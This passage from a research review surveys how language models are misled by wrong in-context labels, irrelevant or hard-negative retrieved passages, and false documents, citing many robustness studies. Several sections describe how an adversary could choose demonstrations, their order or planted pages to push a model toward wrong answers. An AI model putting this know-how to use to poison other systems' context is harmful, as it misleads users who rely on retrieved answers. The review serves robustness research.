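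They also randomised the labels gradually. LLaMA-2-70B's accuracy on film reviews stayed fairly steady until they had randomised 60% of the labels, which they describe as noise in more than half of the examples. But they drew the replacements from the dataset's own two labels, so randomising 60% of the labels makes only about 30% of them wrong.

At that error rate, even a learner with no prior knowledge of sentiment could recover the usual rule from enough examples, so steady accuracy does not show that the model ignores labels. When Kossen and colleagues randomised every label, making about half of them wrong, the same model lost 34.8 points. Most of the loss therefore occurred between error rates of 30% and 50%, roughly where theory predicts that independent errors become hard to overcome.

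### Models that ignore labels resist both kinds of error

A model could withstand random labels because it makes little use of any labels, in which case it should also withstand consistently wrong ones. The table allows a rough check, using Kossen and colleagues' results on film reviews for five of their ten models. The last column is the rate at which a model followed correct labels minus the rate at which it followed swapped ones, so a small number means the model adopted the swap almost completely.

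| Model | Accuracy lost with random labels | Shortfall in following swapped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 3.6 points | 63 points |
| Falcon-7B | 6.8 points | 49 points |
| Falcon-40B | 20.2 points | 15 points |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 28.4 points | 34 points |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 34.8 points | 2 points |

Models that lost little accuracy with random labels were generally less likely to adopt swapped ones. Across the ten models, the correlation between the two columns is about −0.7. The models come from only three families, and the LLaMA-2 models received about twice as many demonstrations as the others, so the exact figure means little. Still, on this task, how a model responds to fully random labels gives some indication of how it will respond to fully swapped ones.

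Partial randomisation gives less warning that a model will follow systematically wrong labels. LLaMA-2-70B hardly lost accuracy when 60% of the labels were randomised, which made about 30% of them wrong, yet it followed the labels almost fully when all of them were swapped. A tester who stopped at 60% randomisation would have judged it robust. However, the two conditions differ in how many labels are wrong as well as in whether the errors are systematic, so the comparison does not separate the effects of these two differences.

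### When memory cannot help

On most of these tasks, a model can use what it knows from training to resist wrong labels. Kossen and colleagues removed this advantage by asking models to identify which of two people had written a private message. The messages had never been public, so the models could learn each person's style only from the demonstrations. The LLaMA-2 models learned to tell the two people apart, and swapping their names throughout made little difference to accuracy. Models therefore seem to struggle with swapped sentiment labels because those labels conflict with what the models learned in training.

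*Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) also uses tasks that models cannot do without demonstrations. In one, the model has to work out which arithmetic operation an unfamiliar symbol stands for. In another, it learns invented words, such as "blimontar glemorax" for "red hat". In each prompt, one demonstration follows the wrong rule. The researchers tested four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

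One wrong demonstration lowered accuracy by 16 points on average and by as much as 58. Accuracy still fell when the prompt also included seven correct demonstrations, although a majority vote would have outweighed the wrong one. How much accuracy fell also depended on where the wrong demonstration appeared.

The models often adopted the wrong rule. On arithmetic questions that a model answered correctly with a clean prompt but wrongly with a corrupted one, the planted rule accounted for 81% of the wrong answers from Qwen3-4B and 71% from Llama-3.2-3B. A confused model choosing at random between two wrong operations would pick the planted one about half the time, so these figures suggest that the models were adopting the rule and not just confused.

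These experiments do not show that an error that follows a rule misleads models more than an arbitrary one. They lack a control condition with an equally wrong number in the same position that no simple operation could produce. If models followed the planted rule but ignored the arbitrary number, the difference would come from the error's plausibility.

When a demonstration was corrupted, the models represented both rules internally. In one late layer, the correct rule had a probability of 62% and the other rule 0% with a clean prompt, compared with 52% and 30% with one corrupted demonstration. Switching off selected attention heads improved accuracy on corrupted prompts by up to 11% in relative terms, but by no more than 2% for Qwen3-4B. Halawi and colleagues obtained a much stronger result by removing five heads from GPT-J.

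### Uniform labels

Liu studied a different pattern, in which every demonstration carries the same label. In the cat-and-dog task, Qwen3-8B never recognised a dog after eight "cat" labels, but got 86% right with balanced labels. None of the six small base models in the study, which had no further training to follow instructions, scored above 12% with uniform labels.

Liu does not state whether all the descriptions labelled "cat" were of cats, so it is unclear how many of the uniform labels were false. The prompt could have been one-sided but free of errors, or half its labels could have been wrong if half the descriptions were of dogs. The experiment therefore shows that a pattern in the labels can mislead a model, but it cannot isolate the effect of false labels.

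The scoring also makes the collapse look larger because Liu counted only questions whose correct answer was the missing label. A model that always answered "cat" would score 0% on these questions and 100% on the cat descriptions, for an overall accuracy of 50%. Some of the effect comes from a general bias towards the repeated label. When Liu corrected for this bias in Pythia-1B, another small model, its score rose from 0% to 60%.

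In a version with four animals, three models scored 78% to 92% with balanced labels and 45% to 73% with random ones. All three scored 0% when every demonstration had the same label and that label was a wrong answer to the test question. Uniform labels did far more harm than random ones here, although the error rates may again have differed. Even with balanced labels, strictly alternating "cat" and "dog" lowered accuracy by 72 to 81 points compared with a shuffled order in Pythia models of at least a billion parameters.

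Liu then replaced the labels with varied nonsense words such as "foo", "vex" and "orb". Four models gave these words a combined probability of 42% to 67% and gave "dog" less than 0.2%. Liu argues that a Bayesian learner should find such labels uninformative and return to the ordinary answer. But a learner could reasonably infer that the answer should be another word from the same list, whatever the description. The result counts against accounts in which a model can infer only meaningful tasks, but perhaps not against Bayesian accounts in general.

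Most of the other experiments would have missed this effect because they compare only the probabilities of the permitted labels. If the correct label, "dog", has a probability of 0.1% and "cat" has 0.05%, these experiments count the answer as correct, even though the model would almost certainly have written something else.

In Llama-3.2-1B, as in GPT-J, the correct answer appeared partway through processing and then disappeared. Logit lens accuracy was nearly 100% in layers 9 to 11 with both balanced and uniform labels, but with uniform labels it had fallen to 0% by layer 14. Different kinds of misleading demonstrations may therefore act at a similar stage, after the model has computed the usual answer.

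### Larger and newer models

These experiments provide little direct evidence about today's leading models. The largest models tested, GPT-3 and LLaMA-2-70B, are several generations old. The experiments from 2025 and 2026 use models with at most 8 billion parameters because they involve examining or altering the models' internal workings.

Larger models may be more vulnerable to misleading demonstrations because they learn more from demonstrations in general. Jerry Wei and colleagues found that large models could override what they had learned in training when the demonstrations had flipped labels, while small ones did not change their predictions. Kossen and colleagues dispute both findings. Their smaller models also responded to flipped labels, and even their largest remained less certain when following flipped labels than ordinary ones. But they agree that larger models react more strongly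 to random labels.

Training for conversation may have the opposite effect. Liu found that two instruction-tuned models lost 52 to 87 points with uniform labels when they received the demonstrations as plain text. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct lost only 18 points when it received them in its chat format. In its own chat format, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did better with uniform labels than with balanced ones. Two models are too few to establish a trend.

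Most of the experiments also took the answer directly from next-word probabilities. A current model that reasons in writing could notice that the labels look wrong, and might mention it or ask what the user intended. Its reasoning could also lead it to adopt the wrong rule. A test on such models should record the reasoning and any objection as well as the final label.

### Demonstrations chosen by an adversary

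An adversary can choose which demonstrations a model sees, how to label them and where to put them. Even simple choices can do much more harm than random errors, as uniform labels did in the four-animal task. Position may matter too, since a single wrong rule lowered performance by 16 points on average but by 58 at worst. Part of that range reflects differences between models and tasks, so an adversary facing one model might gain less from choosing the position than these figures suggest.

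An adversary may not need any false labels. Many systems select demonstrations automatically from a collection of examples, and a selection from a single class would be one-sided even if every label were correct. Liu warns of this risk and suggests ending the prompt with a correctly labelled example from a different class as a precaution. In one test, adding one such example raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when it came last, but had no effect when it came first.

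These figures come from manipulations that the experimenters fixed in advance. An adversary who could compare many sets of demonstrations and keep the most harmful would do at least as much harm as the worst of these manipulations.

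## Experiments with noisy and irrelevant text

Text can make a question harder without supporting any wrong answer. For example, scanning software can drop letters from a page, and a search can return irrelevant pages. Researchers imitate these problems by damaging relevant text or surrounding it with irrelevant text. The added text may be random or may resemble the question, so these experiments also compare unstructured with structured corruption, although the structure is different in kind from that of swapped labels.

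### Damaged words

*Spontaneous Context Restoration* tests how five models with 1 to 32 billion parameters handle damaged words and added irrelevant sentences. The damage never affects the answer choices or the phrase in a passage that contains the answer. Accuracy fell steadily as the damage increased. Deletions and replacements reduced accuracy most, misspellings less, and added sentences least. Accuracy fell more on questions about a passage than on multiple-choice questions about science and common sense, perhaps because models can fill the gaps in the latter from memory.

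To see how models recover, the researchers ran a model on a damaged prompt, replaced its internal state at selected words with the state from an undamaged run, and measured how much the score of the correct answer changed. In the early layers, the replacement mattered most at the damaged words. In later layers, it had little effect there and mattered most at the intact words, then at the last position, where the model produces its answer. The model seems to gather the necessary information from the intact text around the damage.

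The same pattern appeared in small networks trained only on undamaged number sequences, so recovery does not require training on damaged text. Switching off attention heads in any one layer of such a network barely affected recovery. In GPT-J, by contrast, five heads accounted for much of the effect of permuted labels.

Number sequences also show why scattered errors are easy to tolerate. If one number in 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 is wrong, the others still reveal the rule. If someone adds 1 to every number, the sequence looks intact, but the next number becomes 13 instead of 12. The paper excludes cases like this because it covers only corruption that leaves the right answer unchanged. After further training on sequences with half their numbers corrupted, a network could still get half its answers right at 90% corruption, up from 40%, but this training also covered only scattered errors.

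### Decoys in SQuAD 2.0

Sometimes the text is intact but does not answer the question. For *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) paid crowdworkers to write more than 50,000 unanswerable questions for a reading test called SQuAD 2.0. Each question had to fit the topic of a paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a decoy, a phrase that looks like an answer. One paragraph mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act and an unnamed 1937 whaling treaty. The question asks for the name of the treaty, and the decoy is the Act.

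Software can also produce unanswerable questions, either by pairing a question with a different paragraph from the same article or by swapping names, numbers and words in an answerable question. The best of three systems scored 83.0 and 89.6 out of 100 on tests with these two kinds of question, but only 67.6 on the test with human-written ones. The human-written questions were also more varied, so the decoys may not explain the whole difference.

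When the systems wrongly answered a human-written unanswerable question, they gave the exact decoy 49% to 55% of the time, compared with 46% for people. This measure resembles an adoption rate, but it counts only errors and has no baseline. A short paragraph may contain only two or three phrases of the right type, so a reader who guessed among them would often pick the decoy.

### Search results that resemble the question

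Many systems search a collection of documents and put the results in the prompt before the model answers, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The search component, or retriever, often converts the question and each document into a list of numbers and returns the documents whose numbers best match the question's. A document can match well because it resembles the question, yet not contain the answer. Such a document is called a hard negative. For a question about the colour of Napoleon's horse, *The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a passage about the colour of his first wife's horse.

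The researchers gave four small models 10,000 questions that people had typed into Google, each with a passage containing the answer. They then added either high-scoring search results that lacked the answer or random passages from Wikipedia. Each passage was about 100 words long, so prompts with the same number of passages were similar in length. The table shows accuracy with eight added passages and the passage containing the answer placed next to the question.

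| Model | Right passage only | With eight random passages | With eight hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 56.4% | 56.1% | 37.5% |
| MPT-7B | 21.5% | 29.1% | 19.4% |
| Phi-2 | 44.4% | 42.6% | 34.2% |
| Falcon-7B | 43.3% | 37.0% | 24.2% |

Accuracy was 8 to 19 points lower with hard negatives than with the same number of random passages. Random passages helped MPT but hurt Falcon, and their effect depended on the position of the right passage. When that passage was at the far end of the prompt, 18 random passages lowered Llama2's accuracy to 35%.

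The paper is best known for reporting that random documents improve accuracy by up to 35%. That figure is a relative gain from a separate experiment, in which Llama2's accuracy rose from 18.7% to 25.3% when random passages filled the rest of a prompt containing four ordinary search results. Strings of random words also helped, so the benefit did not come from the passages' content. Cuconasu and colleagues suggest that extra text may stop a model's attention from becoming too concentrated, but they do not settle on an explanation.

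These models are now old, but *NanoKnow* (2026) repeats the part with hard negatives on nanochat, a small open model. A single hard negative alone lowered accuracy by 3.2 points on one set of questions and 1.5 on another, compared with no document. When the prompt also contained the right passage, far from the question, accuracy fell from 44.7% with one hard negative to 37.8% with four.

### How distracting is a passage?

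Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, replaced the division into random and hard passages with a scale. They show a model a question and one passage that lacks the answer, and tell it to write "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage does not answer the question. The distracting effect is the probability that the model answers anyway:

distracting effect = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | question, passage)

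A model that knows the answer may give it from memory, regardless of the passage. Amiraz and colleagues therefore use the score mainly to rank passages for the same question. In one experiment, however, they use fixed cut-offs, so memory may affect which passages count as highly distracting.

In that experiment, the prompt contained the right passage and one other. Across seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, the other passage lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 points when its distracting effect was below 0.2, and by 5.9 to 11.5 points when it was above 0.8. The order of passages by distracting effect was also much the same across models, so a second model may be a poor check on the first.

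Amiraz and colleagues also had a model write distracting passages of several types. Passages that only discussed a related topic were the least distracting, and those that presented a wrong answer as a possibility were the most. One passage says that many people wrongly believe Willie Nelson's song "On the Road Again" first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Falcon-3-3B, a small model, then named that film, although the prompt also contained a passage with the correct one. The distracting effect of the passage was 1.00 for Falcon-3-3B but only 0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B. Mentioning a wrong answer seems to distract models more than sharing a topic with the question does, even when the passage rejects that answer and so states nothing false.

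Better search makes the remaining irrelevant passages more distracting. Amiraz and colleagues found this near the top of the search results when they added a second program to re-rank them. A strong retriever's errors are mostly passages that look right, so they are less random than a weak retriever's.

### NoisyBench

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Its benchmark, NoisyBench, draws 2,766 questions from 11 existing tests of search-based answering, reasoning, alignment and tool use. Each question appears in four versions: alone, with random documents, with an unrelated chat history, and with a hard negative. The search-based tests already contained hard negatives. For the others, Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote text intended to make the problem harder without changing the right answer. The table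 gives Gemini-2.5-Pro's own scores.

| Gemini-2.5-Pro | Nothing added | Random documents | Random chat | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published average (harmonic mean) | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| Ordinary average | 80.2 | 74.2 | 67.3 | 57.0 |
| MuSiQue (multi-step questions) | 87.3 | 85.0 | 84.9 | 37.4 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 94.0 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 60.5 |
| AIME25 (competition mathematics) | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
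| Survival Instinct (self-preservation) | 84.4 | 79.3 | 53.7 | 82.5 |

All seven models had their lowest average with hard negatives, but the effect varied widely between tests. On five of the 11 tests, hard negatives lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's score by about 30 to 48 points more than random documents did. On the other six, the extra drop was at most about two points, and on four of those, including AIME25, hard negatives lowered the score less than random documents did.

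The AIME25 result may have to do with the added text, which was much shorter than on the other tests. Another possible reason is that a model cannot solve a mathematics problem by picking a likely phrase from a document. The exception does not hold for every model. DeepSeek-R1 scored 69.8 on AIME25 with random documents and 41.4 with hard negatives.

Using a harmonic mean makes some losses look larger. A harmonic mean of 11 scores is 11 divided by the sum of their reciprocals, so a score near zero can outweigh all the others. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B had the largest drop in the paper, about 80%, when its harmonic mean fell from 32.4 to 6.3 with hard negatives. Its score on one customer-service test fell from 10.2 to 0.8. If that score had stayed at 10.2, the harmonic mean would have fallen only to 18.6. The model's ordinary average fell by 45%, from 48.5 to 26.8.

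Lee and colleagues also make an error that matters for comparing random and structured text. In their table, Gemini-2.5-Pro scores 90.0 on BBQ with random documents and 60.5 with hard negatives. But they write that random distractors lowered its score from 94.0 to 60.5, and they conclude that even random text can make a model misaligned. They make the same mistake with DeepSeek-R1, which scored 87.0 with random documents and 33.7 with hard negatives. The fall on Survival Instinct with random chat supports their conclusion better.

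Some of the BBQ hard negatives may also be more than noise. In BBQ, the right answer is often that the text does not give enough information to decide. One question names two parents and asks which strictly obeys their husband. The added text contains stories about the same people at home, and the model treated one of these stories as evidence. Lee and colleagues had filtered the added text to keep the right answer unchanged, but using such a story as evidence is a different kind of mistake from failing to keep track of a long prompt.

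Written reasoning did not solve the problem. When the added text was more similar to the question, models wrote longer reasoning and were less accurate. Lee and colleagues also compared several answers to the same question with a hard negative, and found that the longer answers were wrong more often. Long reasoning might result from confusion rather than cause it.

### Separating resemblance from length

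Adding text also makes a prompt longer, which can itself reduce accuracy. In *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) started with an excerpt of up to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) that contained the answer, then added unrelated text until the prompt reached 2,048 tokens. The accuracy of gpt-4.1 fell from 57.5% to 30.5% on questions that require several facts, but only from 63.5% to 57.0% on questions with an answer in a single passage. The short excerpts may have left out some of the facts needed for the first type of question, so part of the larger drop may come from questions the model could only guess at.

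In *MUDDLE*, Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of length from the effect of resemblance. They asked 270 questions about long reports, papers and manuals, each time adding two or four other documents. These were either hard negatives for that question or random documents, which were taken from the hard negatives for other questions. Both kinds therefore came from the same searches and had similar page counts.

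| Model | Source document only | Two random | Two hard negatives | Four random | Four hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 76.3% | 76.7% | 73.7% | 74.8% | 70.7% |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 73.3% | 72.2% | 71.1% | 71.1% | 72.6% |
| grok-4.3 | 74.4% | 72.6% | 73.3% | 70.7% | 68.2% |

Hard negatives harmed gpt-5-mini more than random documents did, by 3.0 and 4.1 points, and the combined difference was statistically significant (p = 0.016). The other two models showed no consistent difference. Luo and colleagues ran each test once. The prompts with hard negatives were also still 6% to 11% longer in characters, so even the gpt-5-mini result could be partly due to length.

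The scores also don't show which kinds of errors the models made. The instructions allowed the models to reply "Not answerable", and the scoring counted that as an error, so a lower score could mean that the models were more cautious rather than that they adopted more wrong answers. Accuracy can stay level even when individual answers change, since gains on some questions can offset losses on others.

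These effects are far smaller than those in NoisyBench. Newer models may cope better, but the hard negatives also differ. Luo and colleagues used real documents on the same topic, whereas many of those in NoisyBench came from a model instructed to make the problem harder. MUDDLE probably deserves more weight as evidence of how a system copes with ordinary search results, although an adversary could write text like that in NoisyBench.

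### A few hard negatives do much of the harm

Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, held prompt length fixed and varied the share of hard negatives from 0% to 100%, filling the rest with random passages or a repeated filler sentence. In most of their tests, accuracy fell steeply as that share rose to 10% and only slowly after that. In one case, with prompts of 128,000 tokens, 58% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's total loss in accuracy came in that first 10%, compared with the 10% that an even decline would have produced.

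They explain the shape by the way models divide their attention. A model gives each earlier word a share of attention that grows exponentially with how well it matches what the model is looking for, and the shares must add up to 1. Let *a* be the pull of the added text, relative to the right passage, when all of it is filler, and *b* its pull when all of it is hard negatives. If a share *p* of the added text is hard negatives, the right passage receives roughly

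1 / (1 + (1 − p)a + pb)

of the attention, ignoring the instructions and the question. If hard negatives score 4 higher than filler on the model's matching scale, *b* is e⁴, or about 55, times *a*. In a long prompt, where *a* is large, replacing 10% of the filler with hard negatives multiplies the competing pull by about 6.4 and costs the right passage 84% of its attention. Replacing the other 90% only raises the loss to 98%. Removing most of the hard negatives therefore helps little, and Gao and colleagues found that accuracy recovered substantially only when almost none remained.

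Random labels produced nearly the opposite pattern in LLaMA-2-70B, where most of the loss came only after about 30% of the labels were wrong. A tester who expected the same pattern from hard negatives would badly underestimate the harm from the first few.

Under the attention formula, hard negatives can do harm just by resembling the question, even if each suggests a different wrong answer. In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o had to find one value in a passage that also contained several decoy values. Every wrong answer was one of the decoys, though there were only ten trials per condition. So a model can adopt a wrong answer without several sources agreeing on it.

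Agreement could still add to the harm. Suppose a model gives the right passage 40% of its attention and each of four hard negatives 15%, and chooses the answer whose passages get the most attention in total. The right answer wins by 40 to 15 if the four hard negatives all suggest different answers, but loses by 60 to 40 if they suggest the same one. An experiment could test this by keeping the passages equally long and equally similar to the question, and changing only whether their wrong answers match.

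## Experiments with false documents

A false document states a wrong answer and usually gives some reason to believe it, whereas a hard negative resembles the question but need not support any particular answer. A false document can therefore mislead a model on a question that it would otherwise answer correctly. How often that happens depends heavily on how researchers make the document.

### Building a conflict with memory

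Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, used entity substitution, the older method of replacing a name with a random one of the same type. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan, instead of Germany, in April 1917. They tested T5, an older model they had trained to answer questions from a passage, and kept only the questions it answered correctly with the original text.

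Longpre and colleagues also introduced the memorisation ratio, which is the share of answers that come from memory, counting only those that come from memory or the document. A model that gives 20 answers from memory, 20 from the document and 60 that match neither scores 50%, the same as a model that splits 100 answers evenly between memory and document. The ratio therefore leaves out many of T5's answers. After training on questions that people had typed into Google, T5 rarely gave the substituted name more than half the time, and it gave the original answer in at most about 20% of cases. When Longpre and colleagues examined 40 of the remaining answers, nearly half were inventions that did not appear in the passage. Evidently the altered passages led T5 to make other errors as well as to repeat the substituted name.

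Other methods change more than the name. *Sieve and Sage* (Won, An and Lee, 2026) starts from the statement that the Burj Khalifa is the tallest building in the world. The conflicting document names Taipei 101 instead, and the negated document says that the Burj Khalifa is not the tallest. The adversarial documents change both the answer and the surrounding text, so that they are about a different subject. A negated document offers no replacement answer, so a researcher can measure the drop in accuracy but not an adoption rate.

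### Clues that a name swap leaves behind

Human graders judged 84% of the random same-type swaps grammatical, compared with 98% of the original passages. But a grammatical passage can still contradict itself. The London passage from Xie and colleagues still mentions the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT, when given this passage, named "Washington D.C." as the capital of the United States. A reader can detect the swap from the unaltered words, much as one can infer the rule of a damaged number sequence from the numbers left intact.

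Xie and colleagues had ChatGPT invent supporting details for their coherent passages. In one passage, Néma is the capital of the Kingdom of France, and the supporting details are a government website, a royal palace and the city's museums. A second program checked that each passage supported its answer. The researchers also dropped questions on which a model changed its original answer after reading a passage that supported it, because the model's memory was probably not firm.

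Researchers tested eight models, including GPT-4 and Llama2-70B. When the false passages were made by swapping names, the models tended to answer from memory, especially the three commercial ones, even though the instructions told them to answer from the passage. When the passages were coherent, the models mostly gave the passage's answer. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025), a survey, lists some studies that found models relied too much on memory and others that found they followed documents too readily. Differences in how the documents were made probably explain part of that disagreement.

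When a model's own answer was wrong, the contrary passage gave the right one. GPT-4 was wrong on 48.7% of the initial set of questions about people, places and works, so many of its changed answers were corrections. The result therefore does not mean that the models accepted falsehoods at the same rate.

### Passages on both sides

Xie and colleagues then varied how many passages supported the model's memory and how many opposed it. All the opposing passages for a question gave the same answer. The table shows the memorisation ratio for three of the models.

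| Passages for memory | Passages against | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.7% | 8.9% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 2 | 30.0% | 50.3% | 21.6% |
| 1 | 1 | 43.0% | 65.4% | 58.4% |
| 2 | 2 | 63.3% | 75.4% | 62.9% |
| 2 | 1 | 86.2% | 91.0% | 72.9% |
| 2 | 0 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 96.0% |

GPT-4 kept to its memory in 8.9% of cases when both passages opposed it, and in 65.4% when one passage supported it and one opposed it. The second condition adds a supporting passage but also removes an opposing one. Adding one supporting passage while keeping both opposing ones still raised the ratio from 8.9% to 50.3%, so a single supporting passage can offset much of the effect of two opposing ones.

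GPT-4's answers did not simply follow the number of passages on each side. With two passages contradicting its memory and none supporting it, 8.9% of its answers matched its memory. If its memory had counted as one more passage and its answers had followed the balance of support, that figure would have been about a third. The same rule does fit the case of one supporting passage and two contradicting ones, where it predicts 50%, almost exactly the observed rate. Some passages came from Wikipedia and others from ChatGPT, so the two sides may also have differed in quality.

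The order of the passages also affected some models. Given one passage supporting its memorized answer and one contradicting it, Llama2-7B gave the memorized answer in 33% of cases when the supporting passage came first and 83% when it came last. GPT-4's rate barely changed with the order.

A test in which every document is false represents an adversary who controls everything the model reads. Someone who plants one page among genuine search results would probably succeed less often.

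### Small errors and absurd ones

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) varied how far the false answer was from the truth. They collected 1,294 questions on drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, each with a passage containing the answer. For doses, records and news figures, they multiplied the correct number by ten different factors, from 0.1 to 10. For names and places, they made slight, significant and comical changes, such as replacing "Bob Green" with "Rob Greene", "Bilgorn Grevalle" or "Blob Lawnface".

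When the model's own answer was right and the passage was wrong, GPT-4o adopted the false value in 60.8% of cases and Claude Opus in 31.3%. When its own answer was wrong and the passage was right, Opus followed the passage 90.1% of the time, about as often as GPT-4o, so it was not just ignoring passages. Both models are several generations old, so these scores are out of date.

In all six domains, models adopted the false value less often the further it was from the truth. One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, which is 30 mg according to the reference passage. GPT-4o incorrectly answered 20 mg from memory.

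| Dose in the passage | GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|
| 3 mg | 20 mg |
| 12 mg | 20 mg |
| 30 mg (correct) | 30 mg |
| 45 mg | 45 mg |
| 300 mg | 20 mg |

The model rejected a tenfold overdose but accepted 45 mg, a 50% overdose. It also rejected 12 mg, which is closer than 45 mg to the answer it gave from memory, so distance from that answer does not explain every choice.

If a tester replaced a correct dose of 30 mg with a random number between 0 and 300 mg, only 10% of the replacements would fall within half of the true value, between 15 and 45 mg. The model could recognise most of the others as absurd, so the average adoption rate would understate how often it adopts a believable mistake. The 60.8% figure for GPT-4o has the same weakness to a lesser degree, because it averages over alterations of every size.

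How believable an altered answer is also depends on whether the reference answer is right. Another *ClashEval* example gives the Olympic speed-skating record for 10,000 metres as 49.45 seconds, which would require a speed of about 700 km/h. GPT-4o accepted an altered figure ten times as large, but that figure is more realistic than the reference answer.

### Errors that a model might make itself

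A wrong answer may be especially persuasive if the model already considers it likely. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, tested this on twelve models with answers supplied by outside sources such as tools. In their example, a calculator reports 4 × 28 + 15 as 137 instead of 127. This answer passes a quick check of the last digit, unlike 138, which the calculator could just as easily have reported.

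They describe the effect with a rule about odds. Take the odds that the model gives the suggested answer over some other answer, before and after it sees the suggestion:

new odds = (old odds)<sup>w</sup> × strength of the suggestion

A Bayesian reader would give its first impressions a weight of w = 1. On arithmetic questions, the models' w was between 0.20 and 0.65, so they gave their first impressions too little weight. Suppose w is 0.4 and a suggestion has a strength of 20. A wrong answer that starts at odds of 1 to 100 ends at about 3 to 1 in its favour, so the model will probably adopt it. A wrong answer that starts at 1 to 10,000 ends at 1 to 2, so the model probably won't adopt it.

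Kawada and Kellis also compared sources with the same error rate. Accuracy fell more steeply when a source's errors matched those the model was prone to make than when the errors were random. This comparison separates the kind of error from the number of errors, which few studies do. However, it varies only how plausible an error is to a particular model, and does not test whether several errors that agree do more harm than several that differ.

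### What makes a coherent passage persuasive

A coherent passage is more fluent and consistent than one made by swapping a name, and it may be longer or contain more supporting detail. Xie and colleagues gave ChatGPT two opposing passages, then cut one down to its bare answer. Cutting the passage that contradicted the model's memory reduced that passage's success from 56.7% to 18.8%, while cutting the one that agreed with memory made almost no difference. A claim that contradicts memory seems to need supporting material, but this test removes length and detail together.

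Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, provide indirect evidence about leftover clues. They replaced real names, dates and numbers in 100 Wikipedia introductions with invented ones, keeping totals and the order of events consistent. In the models they tested this way, accuracy on questions about the text fell as they replaced up to half of these items, then partly recovered as they replaced the rest. Half-altered passages, like the London passage, mix familiar facts with statements that contradict them, whereas a fully altered passage has no such conflict because it describes people and places that do not exist.

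When models made reasoning errors on the fully altered texts, they gave the original, real-world answer in only 1.0% to 3.2% of cases. Familiar content can therefore help a model reason even if the model isn't simply recalling the answer, and an error on an altered document is weak evidence that the model answered from memory.

How a text introduces a falsehood also matters. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested Minerva-7B on the same 25 falsehoods in different forms, keeping the question and the request to correct mistakes the same. The model made 18 errors when the prompt took the falsehood for granted, but only three when the prompt attributed it to an invented source. One small model and 25 facts are limited evidence, but a document that mentions a falsehood in passing might be more dangerous than one that argues for it.

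A cleaner test of consistency would compare two versions of the London passage, one that keeps the Washington Monument and one that replaces it with an invented London landmark. The two would have nearly the same length, detail and style, so a higher adoption rate for the second would show the effect of removing the clue.

False passages reduce accuracy more than the same number of unrelated ones. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, mixed up to five useful passages with five others for each of 500 trivia questions. Mistral-7B, a small open model, answered 71.4% of the questions correctly when the added passages belonged to other questions, but 41.6% when they supported a plausible wrong answer. The same was true of people in *Attacking Open-domain Question Answering by Injecting Misinformation* (2021),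 where crowdworkers read a real passage with three others. They gave the exact answer 87% of the time when those three were random and 69% when they were fake.

### Do larger and newer models resist better?

The evidence on model size conflicts. As Longpre and colleagues increased T5 from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, its memorisation ratio on familiar questions rose from under 15% to at least 50%. Xie and colleagues also found that larger models more often still answered from memory after a name swap. In *Too Big to Fool*, Samsami, Richter and colleagues (2024) added false hints, such as "the correct answer is A", to multiple-choice questions. In all four model families, the larger model lost a smaller share of its accuracy. Both sizes used true hints almost perfectly, so the larger models were not simply ignoring hints.

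According to *MillStone* (2025), *ConflictBank*, a study of 533,000 claims, found that larger models were more susceptible than smaller ones in the same family, and that subtle conflicts caused more confusion than explicit errors. Larger models may be better at detecting a crude swap or an unsupported hint, but no better at rejecting a misleading passage that fits their existing knowledge. Size is probably a poor guide to susceptibility in any case. Kawada and Kellis found large differences between models of the same size, and found that the same suggestions could help a weak model but harm a strong one.

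Newer models can also be misled. In *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?* (2025), every model had a memorisation ratio below 20% after reading a single piece of misinformation, even though each was tested only on questions it could answer without it. Models may follow an error even when they can recognise it. On logic problems, the models Kawada and Kellis tested adopted 93% to 100% of suggested answers that they had correctly rejected when asked to check them separately.

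Models resisted false reports much more in *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026), which asked them whether claims were true. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 6% of false claims about known facts without any report, 16% after three identical reports and 31% after three reports in different words. It accepted genuine updates to known facts at similar rates (6%, 11% and 41%), so it resisted changes to known facts whether or not they were true. The task may also explain some of the difference from earlier results. Asking a model to judge a claim prompts it to question the report, whereas *ClashEval* and Xie and colleagues told models to answer from the document.

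Real documents may do less harm than invented ones. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) searched for evidence against medical answers that a model had given in all eight attempts. Across three tests, this evidence overturned 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong answers but only 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones. An adversary could probably write more convincing evidence against a true answer than honest sources contain. However, some models were still easy to sway. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, abandoned up to 28.3% of its correct answers. None of these studies covers the leading models of late 2026.

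### One falsehood repeated, or several different ones

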